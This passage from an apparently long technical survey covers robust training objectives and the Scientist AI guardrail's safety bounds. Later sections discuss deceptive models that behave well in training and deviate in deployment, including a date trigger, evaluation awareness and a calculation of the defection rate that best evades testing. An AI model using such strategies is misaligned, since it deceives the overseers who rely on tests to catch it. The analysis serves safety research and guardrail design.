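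They attribute this to DoReMi setting each domain's weight from that domain's loss alone, ignoring how training on one domain affects the others. A method that estimated these cross-effects during training beat the equal mixture every time, but only by 0.27 points on average. The comparison used average perplexity, so it does not show how well DoReMi does on its own worst-domain objective.

The best data mixture can change with model size and the amount of data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that the best share of knowledge-rich text grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that domain rankings based on a small amount of data reversed with ten times as much. They also observed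 that DoReMi's weights swing widely when a model sees each example only once, so a stable average may require going through much of the data.

Other results show that some transfer is possible. *MixMin* (2025) used very small models to choose data mixtures, which took 0.15% of the compute needed to train a 410-million-parameter model. The mixtures lowered the larger model's loss on the target data in every case and improved its accuracy in most.

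Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models of a million parameters each on different mixtures and used regression to predict the best mixture. The predicted ranking of 64 mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for billion-parameter models. The method matched or exceeded DoReMi with a tenth of the computation. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, found a correlation of only 0.73 between models of a million and a billion parameters, but above 0.89 when the small models had at least 15 million. *RegMix* predicted the loss on web text, however, while *Olmix* used an average over 52 tasks.

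Learned mixtures can therefore beat simple ones, but recent successes owe little to worst-group objectives. The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3, a family of open language models, using the base method from *Olmix*, which minimizes average loss over tasks and limits how often the model sees the same text. In a test with 64 domains, a version that reused parts of earlier mixtures improved results by 11.6% over using each domain in proportion to its size. *RegMix-D* (2026) changes the mixture during training and had a higher average score on 13 tasks than DoReMi, RegMix or proportions chosen by people. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) concludes that small models inevitably introduce some bias, although their mixtures can outperform simple rules for the same budget.

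These later studies mostly measured average performance, so they are weak evidence about rare kinds of question.

### A speech model with random targets

A study of speech recognition shows that a strict worst-case objective can perform worse than equal weights. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model to fill in hidden parts of recordings by predicting labels from four codebooks. Each codebook is a fixed random table that assigns a label to each short stretch of sound, and each was treated as a group. All four groups contained the same recordings, so the groups did not represent speakers, accents or languages.

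They then fine-tuned the model on five languages. With equal weights on the codebooks, the average word error rate was 8.9%. Putting all the weight on the codebook with the highest loss gave 9.1%. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights, which keeps every codebook in use, gave the best result, 8.4%. In one training step with the penalty, the four losses ranged from 3.41 to 3.58 and the weights from 23% to 28%. Without the penalty, a codebook with a loss of 3.35 received all the weight, although the others had losses between 3.29 and 3.31. Such small differences may be weak evidence of which codebook needs more training.

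Portuguese had the least data, about 2% of the pretraining audio, and its error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.7%. The objective did not treat Portuguese as a group, so this improvement came from better features overall, not from a bound on the loss for Portuguese.

### Protecting groups of people

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they choose. If 90% of them prefer short answers and 10% prefer detailed ones, training on the pooled choices mostly serves the majority.

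Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 as a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict people's choices, and the language model then trains to get high rewards. MaxMin-RLHF sorts people into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

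Group Robust Preference Optimization, proposed by Ramesh and colleagues in the same year, needs no reward model but does need named groups. It builds on direct preference optimization, which gives each comparison the loss

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities the current and original models assign to an answer, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The method averages this loss within each group and, as in group DRO, shifts weight towards groups with higher losses. Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a different algorithm for reinforcement learning.

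Both methods improved results for the worst-served group in their original experiments. Later variants drop the named groups and guard against any distribution of preferences within a set distance of the training data. The noise-floor problem can arise here too, because an objective based on raw losses favours a group whose members often disagree with one another.

These methods concern minorities, but their groups can want different answers to the same question, so the model has to compromise. A factual question has the same correct answer whoever asks it, so success at balancing preferences is weak evidence of whether a predictor would be accurate on rare questions.

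Reducing social bias can also be a different goal from accuracy. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) fine-tuned BERT models with DRO, grouping sentences by the demographic attributes they mention, such as gender or religion. They report much less bias with little loss of performance. One of their aims is for a model to give "his" and "her" equal probability in a sentence about a doctor when nothing else indicates the doctor's gender. That may be desirable in many applications, but it differs from matching how often each word occurs.

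### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model solved them. They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

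Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of +1 while the others get −1, the correct answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58.

Panaganti and colleagues recorded how often at least one of eight answers to a problem was correct, and sorted the problems into ten groups by this rate. The groups changed as the model improved. One method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a smoothed average S of each group's training loss and multiplies the advantages in that group by e^(0.65S), up to a cap. Groups with higher losses therefore have more influence on each update.

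A second method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps these weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model writes per problem, with the average fixed at four. If the training signal from a single answer has variance v, using n answers reduces it to about v/n, and total noise is lowest when n is proportional to √v. For two equally common groups with variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is 2 and 6 answers per problem, which gives an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 if every problem gets four answers.

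They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct on the test problems, using the best checkpoint from each run:

| Model | Standard training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

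The gains of 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points are in average performance. Panaganti and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group in a smaller test on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with an ordinary form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. This is direct evidence of a benefit to the worst group, though the model trained with Prompt-GDRO still got about 60% of those problems wrong.

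Hard problems were common in these experiments. At the end of training, about 45% of the problems were still in the group that the smallest model solved least often. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO gave problems that the model could already solve some of the time more weight than their share of the data, and it didn't put most of its weight on the hardest group.

The loss that determines the weights may help explain this. Its main term is minus the average advantage, and the advantages for each problem add up to zero. Just before an update, that term is therefore zero whether a problem is easy or hopeless, so it does not measure how often the model fails.

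Even a large weight on a problem the model almost never solves would achieve little. If all the answers are wrong, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero whatever the weight. Only a small penalty for moving away from the original model still affects training. When the chance of a correct answer is 1%, four answers are all wrong 96% of the time. With 12 answers, about the most that Rollout-GDRO assigned to any problem, they are all wrong 89% of the time.

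## Giving high-stakes queries a fixed share of a world model's training

None of these experiments set its weights by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Bengio and colleagues include a rule of this kind in their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, where they require at least a fixed share of their predictor's training to go to queries that matter for safety. The predictor is a world model, meaning it should be able to answer questions about anything words can describe.

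### The predictor and its guardrail

The predictor takes a statement, along with any context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05.

Before training, software sorts the text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that someone said something. The predictor learns to explain these records using unobserved statements, called latent variables, which must include the claim itself. To explain why an engineer wrote that a dam is safe, the predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the dam being safe.

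The guardrail is a check that runs before the system releases an answer. Software asks the predictor for the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers have described in words. It asks twice, once assuming that the user gets the answer and once assuming that the user doesn't. It then compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

added risk = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if it is withheld

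If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the user gets no prediction. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% risk of harm from releasing that estimate, so the software withholds the answer. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that the same network answers queries from both the user and the guardrail.

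Suppose the risk of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 5% if it releases the answer. Releasing it raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 1:19, an increase of 3.96 in log-odds, so any threshold below 3.96 blocks the answer. But if the predictor estimates the risk at 0.1% in both cases, the estimated increase is zero and the user gets the answer.

### The required share

The training objective J is an average of the losses on single queries, drawn from a distribution π that the developers choose. Requirement 5.17 of the paper sets a minimum for the share of safety-relevant queries:

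π(safety-relevant queries) ≥ τ_s

These queries include the guardrail's questions and every query whose released answer could change the probability of H. The paper requires τ_s to be positive but doesn't specify a value.

A limit on dangerous errors follows from this requirement if four premises hold:

1. Developers can generate safety-relevant queries like those the system will face.
2. Each of these queries has a correct answer that can serve as a training target.
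3. The training loss measures how far the predictor is from that target.
4. Training makes the total loss small.

Safety-relevant queries have a fixed share τ_s of the training weight, so their mean excess loss is at most ε/τ_s, where ε is the total excess loss. Bengio and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from the form of their objective.

### What a tenth of the training buys

With log loss, reporting a true 5% risk as 0.1% has an excess loss of

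0.05 × ln(0.05/0.001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999) = 0.148 nats

If the predictor misstates a fraction f of the safety queries in this way, it adds 0.148 × f × τ_s nats to the total excess loss, so f is at most ε/(0.148τ_s). With a total excess loss ε of 0.001 nats and a safety share τ_s of 10%, f is at most 6.8%. If safety queries appeared only at a natural frequency of one in 100,000, misstating all of them would add just 0.0000015 nats, which is within the 0.001 limit.

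The table gives the largest fraction of safety queries that the predictor could misstate in this way:

| Share of training | Total excess loss of 0.001 nats | 0.000001 nats | 0.000000015 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | all | 68% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 68% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 1.4% | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 |

A limit of 6.8% is much better than no limit, but it is weak protection for a guardrail. If the errors fell at random, someone trying one dangerous request after another would get past the guardrail after about 15 attempts on average. Lowering the limit to one in a million at a 10% share requires a total excess loss of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats, roughly 68,000 times lower than 0.001. Raising the share can achieve little of this reduction, because even going from 10% to 100% lowers the limit only tenfold.

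The bound is also weaker for smaller risks. These are the limits at a 10% share and a total excess loss of 0.001 nats:

| True risk | Reported risk | Excess loss | Largest fraction of safety queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.148 nats | 6.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.041 nats | 24% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 nats | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0014 nats | all |

A 0.1% risk of catastrophe may well be too high to accept, yet the predictor could understate every such risk tenfold. The guardrail works in log-odds, where a tenfold understatement is an error of about 2.3 whether the true risk is 1% or 0.1%. But log loss penalizes the error at 0.1% only a tenth as much as the error at 1%.

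Bengio and colleagues require only that the objective have the Bayesian posterior as its single optimum, so it need not be log loss. Squared error in log-odds would be about 5.3 in both cases, so it would guard against errors on small risks much better than log loss does. But a developer would need to know the target probability to compute it, whereas log loss can be computed from what happened.

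### Generating the queries

Software can easily write queries of the right form by attaching the guardrail's two questions to any ordinary query. Deciding which ordinary queries belong in the safety set is harder, because it depends on whether their answers could lead to harm. If developers used the predictor's risk estimates to decide, queries whose danger it underestimated would drop out of the set and get less training. Selecting whole topics, such as toxicology or dams, avoids this problem but spreads the weight over many harmless queries.

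The bound also applies only to the mixture of safety queries used in training. If one in 10,000 of those queries concerns a particular kind of danger, and the whole set makes up 10% of training, that danger makes up only one part in 100,000 of training.

### Targets for events that have not happened

In principle, every safety query has a correct answer, its posterior probability, but nobody can look it up, and computing it exactly is generally infeasible.

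Rain forecasts can be checked against a large number of outcomes. If the true risk is 5%, each outcome favours a 5% forecast over a 0.1% forecast by 0.148 nats on average, so about 20 outcomes are enough to favour it by 20 to 1. Distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk with the same confidence takes over 2,000 outcomes. For catastrophes, there are few outcomes or none. The guardrail also has to compare releasing an answer with withholding it, and only the result of the system's actual choice can be observed.

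Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, suggests asking about the probability of a future harm instead of whether it will occur. The outcome is uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of this harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already either true or false. This makes the question precise, but labeling the statement true or false still requires an estimate of the posterior.

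Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned is true rather than what a person would say. Bengio describes his approach as a partial solution and cannot completely rule out that the meaning of the latent variables drifts during training. If "harm" came to mean "harm that someone would report", the predictor could have a low loss and still be predicting the wrong thing.

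The targets therefore have to come from inference. Bengio and colleagues describe one way to arrange this, which splits the objective in two:

J = J_past + J_future

J_past measures how well the predictor's explanations fit the recorded data. J_future measures how well its forecasts follow from those explanations, which stay fixed during this part of the training. The paper also requires that every future event work by the same causal mechanism as some past one. An accident that has never happened can then have a target built from familiar factors, such as the strength of concrete, the frequency of floods and the habits of operators.

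The target is only as accurate as those parts. If the explanations understate how often a spillway gate jams, a forecast that follows exactly from them will understate the risk of a dam failure. The guardrail's questions about future harm belong to J_future, so giving them extra weight here makes the forecasts match the explanations more closely but doesn't improve the explanations.

Extra weight can even do harm when a target is wrong. Suppose the inferred target is 0.1% but the posterior is 5%. An answer of 5% then has an excess loss of 0.046 nats and an answer of 0.1% has none, so a larger weight pushes the predictor harder towards the false answer. If a fraction φ of the targets are wrong in this way and the others are right, the limit becomes

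misstated fraction ≤ φ + ε/(0.148τ_s)

where ε is now the excess loss measured against the inferred targets. Even a training loss of exactly zero leaves φ in place. To keep the misstated fraction below one in a million, fewer than one target in a million can be wrong, and no choice of τ_s affects that.

### Consistency between answers

A predictor's answers can be checked against each other without labels. By the law of total probability, the probability of an event X must equal the sum of P(z) × P(X | z) over the possible states z of another variable. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of facing a major flood, and its chance of failing is 41% in a flood and 1% otherwise. Its total risk of failure is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5%. If a predictor gives these figures but puts the total risk at 0.1%, its answers are inconsistent, and a training objective can penalize the difference.

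But the predictor could put the chance of failure at 0.55% in a flood and 0.05% otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.1%, and all the answers agree. Records of how similar dams fared in floods might expose the error. A consistency requirement helps because other answers must then agree with a false estimate, and the data may contradict some of them. If the data contradict none of them, a consistent understatement adds nothing to the loss.

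Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured this kind of consistency in seven recent language models, none of them trained as a Scientist AI. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each state of a hidden variable, and the probability of the event given each state. The models had to infer the hidden variable from records, such as an inspection log that pointed to one of three faults. Potash knew the true probabilities because he had set them when constructing the items. The table gives average differences in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%:

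| Model | Inconsistency | Error of the direct answer | Error when inconsistency was at most 0.1 | Error when inconsistency was above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
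| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Inconsistent answers were less accurate in every model, partly because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong. Consistent answers still had substantial errors, so a low inconsistency loss does not mean that a model's answers are close to the truth. The most consistent model's average error was about four times its average inconsistency.

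Inconsistency also doesn't show which estimate to correct. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash was most inconsistent, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than the figure calculated from its other answers. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated figure was worse: its average error was 1.09, compared with 0.75 for the direct answer. Training that model's direct answers to match its calculations would often have made them less accurate.

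The results are more encouraging about large contradictions. A direct answer of 0.1% when the other answers imply 5% is an inconsistency of 3.96, more than ten times the average for any of the seven models, so it would stand out. But Potash kept only items whose true probabilities for the event and the hidden states were between 10% and 90%, so the test gives little direct evidence about low-probability events. The Scientist AI objective also combines consistency with fit to the data, which may work better than consistency alone.

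### How small the loss can get

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the original proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expected more computing power to bring the predictor closer to the objective's single optimum. The 2026 paper claims accuracy in the limit of unlimited data and computation and leaves the size of the error in real training to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make some mistakes. He also said that the current guarantees require training from scratch, while LawZero planned to begin with smaller models and with fine-tuning existing ones. No published result yet shows how low such a predictor's loss can get.

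A loss as low as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats would be very hard to verify. If every case were as uncertain as a 70% chance of rain, measuring the average loss with a standard error that small would take about 700 trillion cases. The evaluator would also need to know the noise floor just as precisely. Testing safety queries directly takes far fewer cases. If the predictor misstated none of the answers to three million randomly drawn queries, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misstates fewer than one in a million. But this test works only for queries whose right answers are known.

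The paper's own accuracy guarantee has a similar weakness for rare queries. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all queries it will receive in use. It follows that the share of those queries with confident errors, such as reporting a risk below 1% when the posterior is above 2%, shrinks towards zero. They call this guarantee distributional in Remark 4.15. After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. If one query in 50,000 produces a confident error and one in 100,000 is dangerous, every dangerous query could be among the errors.

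The paper's assumption applies to queries in use, where safety queries may be far rarer than in training. A fixed training share would help if the assumption also held for the training distribution. If the model then made confident errors on one training query in 100,000, and safety queries made up 10% of training, it could make such errors on at most one safety query in 10,000.

### Whether the weights contain a preference

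Developers who reserve a tenth of training for questions about harm want to avoid harm. Scientist AI is supposed to have no preferences about what happens in the world, but weighting its training this way may seem to give it one.

The weights depend only on the query, so the true probabilities remain the best answers. The weights also apply equally to overestimates and underestimates of risk. If the true risk is 5%, reporting 20% has an excess loss of 0.094 nats and reporting 0.1% has an excess loss of 0.148 nats, and any weight multiplies both by the same factor. An objective biased toward caution would reward overstating the risk, as extra weight on harmful outcomes does.

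Before training reaches the optimum, the weights do affect which errors remain. A predictor with limited capacity may become more accurate about dams and less accurate about football. This trade-off reflects the developers' judgment about where accuracy matters most, but it doesn't favour one answer about a dam over another.

The paper adds a condition on the query distribution, π. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, nothing in the past distinguishes them, and the designers count only damage to the first town as harm. Swapping the towns in every possible future leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require π to give a query the same weight after any such swap, so questions about the second town must be as common in training as questions about the first. The mix of queries then doesn't show which town the designers want to protect.

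This condition can conflict with the minimum share. If the storm were equally likely to hit any of 50 towns, questions about each town could make up at most 2% of the training, so the designers could not reserve 10% for the one they care about. Real towns differ in ways that past data record, so exact swaps that a short query can describe are probably uncommon. Without such swaps, the condition requires little, and the main safeguard is that the optimum stays the same.

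A related requirement forbids any training signal based on the consequences of a predictor's answers. Fixing the weights in advance from the wording of the queries is compatible with this requirement. Adjusting the weights or choosing between versions of the predictor based on which released answers had good results would violate it.

### What the paper proves

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper as a formal safety case. Its main result, Theorem 5.26, does not contain τ_s. At every step of training,

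probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with never releasing an answer. The paper sorts randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase a band's dangerous fraction.

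In every band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times its initial value, and the initial value is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

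The training share affects this argument only indirectly, by determining how much loss a dangerous predictor must have. Suppose every query in a safety set has a true risk of 5%, and a predictor reports 0.1% for each. With a 10% share, its total excess loss is at least 0.0148 nats, so it cannot be in any lower band. At the natural frequency of one in 100,000, it could be in any band above 0.0000015 nats. But R_shell is taken from the worst band, so removing dangerous predictors from the low bands doesn't improve the theorem's bound if a higher band has a larger fraction of them. An appendix bounds each band separately and weights each bound by the probability that training is in that band. That version of the bound would improve if training reached the low bands.

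The theorem assumes the limit on C_bad. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training includes no signal about the consequences of answers, and that R_shell should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They prove neither claim for a real network and note that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous predictors, which would refute a claim that they are rare if it found many but would not prove the claim if it found none.

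The safety argument also requires the guardrail to work well enough when the predictor is exactly right, and checking each answer separately does not ensure this. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would release 40 answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds of harm. If their effects add up, together they raise a 0.1% risk of harm to 3.5%.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the wider Scientist AI proposal, argues that the case for a system without goals covers only the predictor itself. Other software could use the predictor's answers to pursue goals, and preventing that is a matter of governance.

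## Deviations that the weights do not reach

Suppose the weighting works as intended. High-stakes queries make up a tenth of the training, their targets are correct, and the total excess loss is low. The predictor could still deviate on a few of those queries, on consequential queries that the developers left out of the high-stakes set, or on queries with a feature that never occurs in training.

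### A few errors inside the weighted set

If high-stakes queries carry 10% of the weight in the training objective and the total excess loss is 0.000001 nats, the predictor can still report a 5% risk as 0.1% on one high-stakes query in 15,000. If users send a billion queries a day and one in 100,000 is high-stakes, that allows about two false reassurances every three days. If the deviation is selective, these would occur where they do the most damage.

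The mean loss can be low even when the loss on some queries is high. CVaR reduces this problem. If c is the average excess loss over the worst fraction α of high-stakes queries, the misstated fraction is at most αc/0.148. With c = 0.001 and α = 0.1%, that is one in 148,000, whereas a plain average of 0.001 over the same set allows one in 148. When the target is itself a probability, developers can compute the excess loss on each query, so noisy outcomes don't fill the worst 0.1%. Wrong targets still can, and one wrong target in 1,000 is enough to fill it entirely.

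Small risks need a different loss, because log loss hardly protects them. To score estimates of very rare events, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here p is the true probability and q the reported one. The penalty depends only on their ratio, so reporting a tenth of the true risk gives a penalty of 6.7 whether that risk is 5% or one in a million. Reporting ten times the true risk gives a penalty of 1.4. The true probability still minimizes the expected loss, so the asymmetry doesn't reward exaggeration. The drawback is that the loss is noisy when developers compute it from outcomes. A single accident to which the predictor gave a probability of 0.1% adds about 1,000. The loss is also infinite when the reported probability is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper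 Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a variant that stays finite.

### Consequential queries that nobody classed as high-stakes

The answer to a routine-looking engineering question, such as how long a rubber seal lasts, may decide whether a dam's operators replace the seal on a spillway gate. Requirement 5.17 formally covers such questions, so leaving them out would violate it, but we cannot assume that developers can recognize them in advance.

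If unrecognized queries of this kind make up one in 100,000 ordinary queries, and ordinary queries get 90% of the training weight, the mean excess loss on the unrecognized queries can be as high as ε/(0.9 × 0.00001). For ε = 0.001, that is 111 nats, slightly worse than the limit of 100 nats without weighting.

The guardrail gives some protection because it checks this answer too. But if the predictor overestimates the life of the seal, then for the same reason it will probably underestimate the harm from releasing the answer.

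CVaR over all queries would restore a limit on error without requiring anyone to classify the queries, but only for sets of queries above its minimum protected share. Multicalibration would help if one of its rules selected questions about parts of dams and there were enough of those questions to measure a bias.

### A feature that marks deployment

Suppose every training query dates from before 2027, and the predictor deviates only on later ones. The training distribution contains no later queries, so the deviation adds nothing to the loss, however large it is and however the training data are weighted. The limit on concentrated error assumes that training covers the queries the predictor will receive in use, and that assumption fails here. Group DRO, CVaR and multicalibration only reweight or check the training data, so they cannot restore the limit.

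Evan Hubinger gives the date as an example of such a feature in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on models that behave well in training and badly afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

Developers can protect against deviations that depend on a known feature by including that feature in the training queries. Software writes many of the queries for a Scientist AI, so it can date some of them 2035 and copy the format of real requests. The targets come from inference, so developers can train on these queries without waiting until 2035. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, which rules out deviations that depend on counting or recalling earlier requests.

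Even if training and deployment queries were indistinguishable, a system with a goal of its own could deviate at random. Hubinger considers one that gains if it deviates at least once in use. Suppose it faces T tests, a single deviation in testing stops its release, and it then answers D queries. If it deviates with probability q each time, its chance of success is

(1 − q)ᵀ × [1 − (1 − q)ᴰ]

This chance is largest when (1 − q)ᴰ = T/(T + D). The maximum is 0.37% with 100 times as many tests as queries in use, 25% with equal numbers, and 95% with 100 times as many queries in use as tests. Hubinger adds that such a system might deviate more often on the inputs that matter most to it, which could be worse still. A predictor without goals would not follow this strategy, but testing alone cannot establish that a predictor has no goals.

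### How many errors a harm needs

These gaps matter less if serious harm requires many errors. Bengio and colleagues restrict their safety argument to harms that require either many deviations at the guardrail or very large ones, and so are unlikely to follow from one mistaken prediction.

Their illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm many initially healthy users, the chatbot would need to give each user a long series of replies that make them more vulnerable, and the guardrail would have to pass every reply. With 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users, the guardrail's predictor would have to wrongly classify 10,000 replies as safe. Suppose 1% of the predictors at a given level of loss make any particular error. If the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

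The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent. If each error has a rate of 1%, the dangerous fraction can be anywhere from zero to 1%, and it is 1% when the same 1% of predictors make every error. One false estimate, for example that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 reassurances. Errors in trained networks often share a cause. In Waterbirds, networks misclassified many images because they relied on the background.

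Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. The quantity R_shell in Theorem 5.26 is the actual fraction of dangerous predictors, however their errors are related. The objection therefore does not affect the theorem, but the illustration gives little reason to think that R_shell is tiny.

An appendix to their paper gives a geometric reason. It treats a predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. If all directions are equally likely, the share of the squared deviation that falls on m harm-relevant dimensions out of d is m/d on average and is rarely far from that. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them relevant to harm, the average share is 1%, and the chance that it reaches 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

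But a network computes all its answers from shared parameters, so its deviations may not point in every direction equally often. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful deviations can stop being rare if they line up with directions in which predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss. Nobody has measured whether harmful deviations line up this way.

Other harms depend on a single answer, such as confirmation that a recipe for a toxin works. When harm requires one error instead of 10,000, the illustrative fraction of dangerous predictors is 1%. If 1,000 different answers could each cause a disaster, and the errors are again independent, 99.996% of predictors get at least one of them wrong. Independence here makes a dangerous error almost certain to exist, though someone would still have to ask the question that produces it. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest,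 uncoordinated mistakes, so their argument does not cover much of this category.

Hubinger also considers how much safer a system becomes if harm takes several failures. Suppose it has passed T tests without a failure, every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, and failures are independent at a given rate. The chance of at least k failures in D later queries is then about (D/(T + D))ᵏ:

| Failures needed for harm | 100 times more tests than uses | As many tests as uses | 100 times more uses than tests |
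|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 25% | 98% |
| 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero | about 10⁻⁴³ |

Requiring a second failure before harm occurs helps a great deal when testing is extensive, but hardly at all when use far exceeds testing. If the failures share a cause, the first row of the table applies however many failures the harm requires.

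### Searching for the worst input

Adversarial training replaces the named groups of group DRO with inputs that an adversary searches for. If L_x(θ) is the loss on input x, and X contains every input the adversary may try, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over x in X of L_x(θ) ]

A computer can compare the losses of 50 groups but cannot try every possible text, so an adversary, which may be a person or a program, looks for inputs on which the model does badly. The developers add these inputs to the training data, and the adversary searches again. This could in principle close all three gaps, because the adversary may find a rare error inside the high-stakes set, a consequential query outside it, or a feature that triggers a deviation.

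The resulting limit depends on how close the search comes to finding the largest loss. If the worst loss found is 2 nats and the true maximum is 5, training may not reduce the larger error. Searches can also have sharply diminishing returns. If each further failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a thousandfold increase in search time finds only about ten more. Cryptographic results show that no efficient test can find certain deliberately planted deviations.

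Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a framework for worst-case training that does not require perfect accuracy. As Hubinger describes it, the model must do well on average and always behave acceptably, and honest mistakes count as acceptable. The hope is that avoiding deliberate harm is much easier than avoiding every error. This standard is too weak for a guardrail, because an honest underestimate of a risk can let a dangerous answer through.

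Hubinger develops Christiano's relaxed version, in which the adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "a request from a working chemical plant after 2030". This addresses features that nobody can reproduce in training. The objective approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use by

max over descriptions of [ P(the situation arises) × P(unacceptable behaviour in that situation) ]

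If a situation arises in 1% of uses and the model misbehaves in 2% of those, the product of the two rates is 0.02%. The training objective is to lower the largest such product. But nobody can run a model on a description of a situation, so an overseer has to estimate the misbehavior rate by examining how the model works. Hubinger expects this estimate to depend heavily on how good the overseer's tools are and whether a model could deceive those tools.

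### An attempt to eliminate injurious text

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) tested adversarial training on a language task. One model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, had to block any proposed sentence that introduced an injury, and each such sentence it let through counted as a failure.

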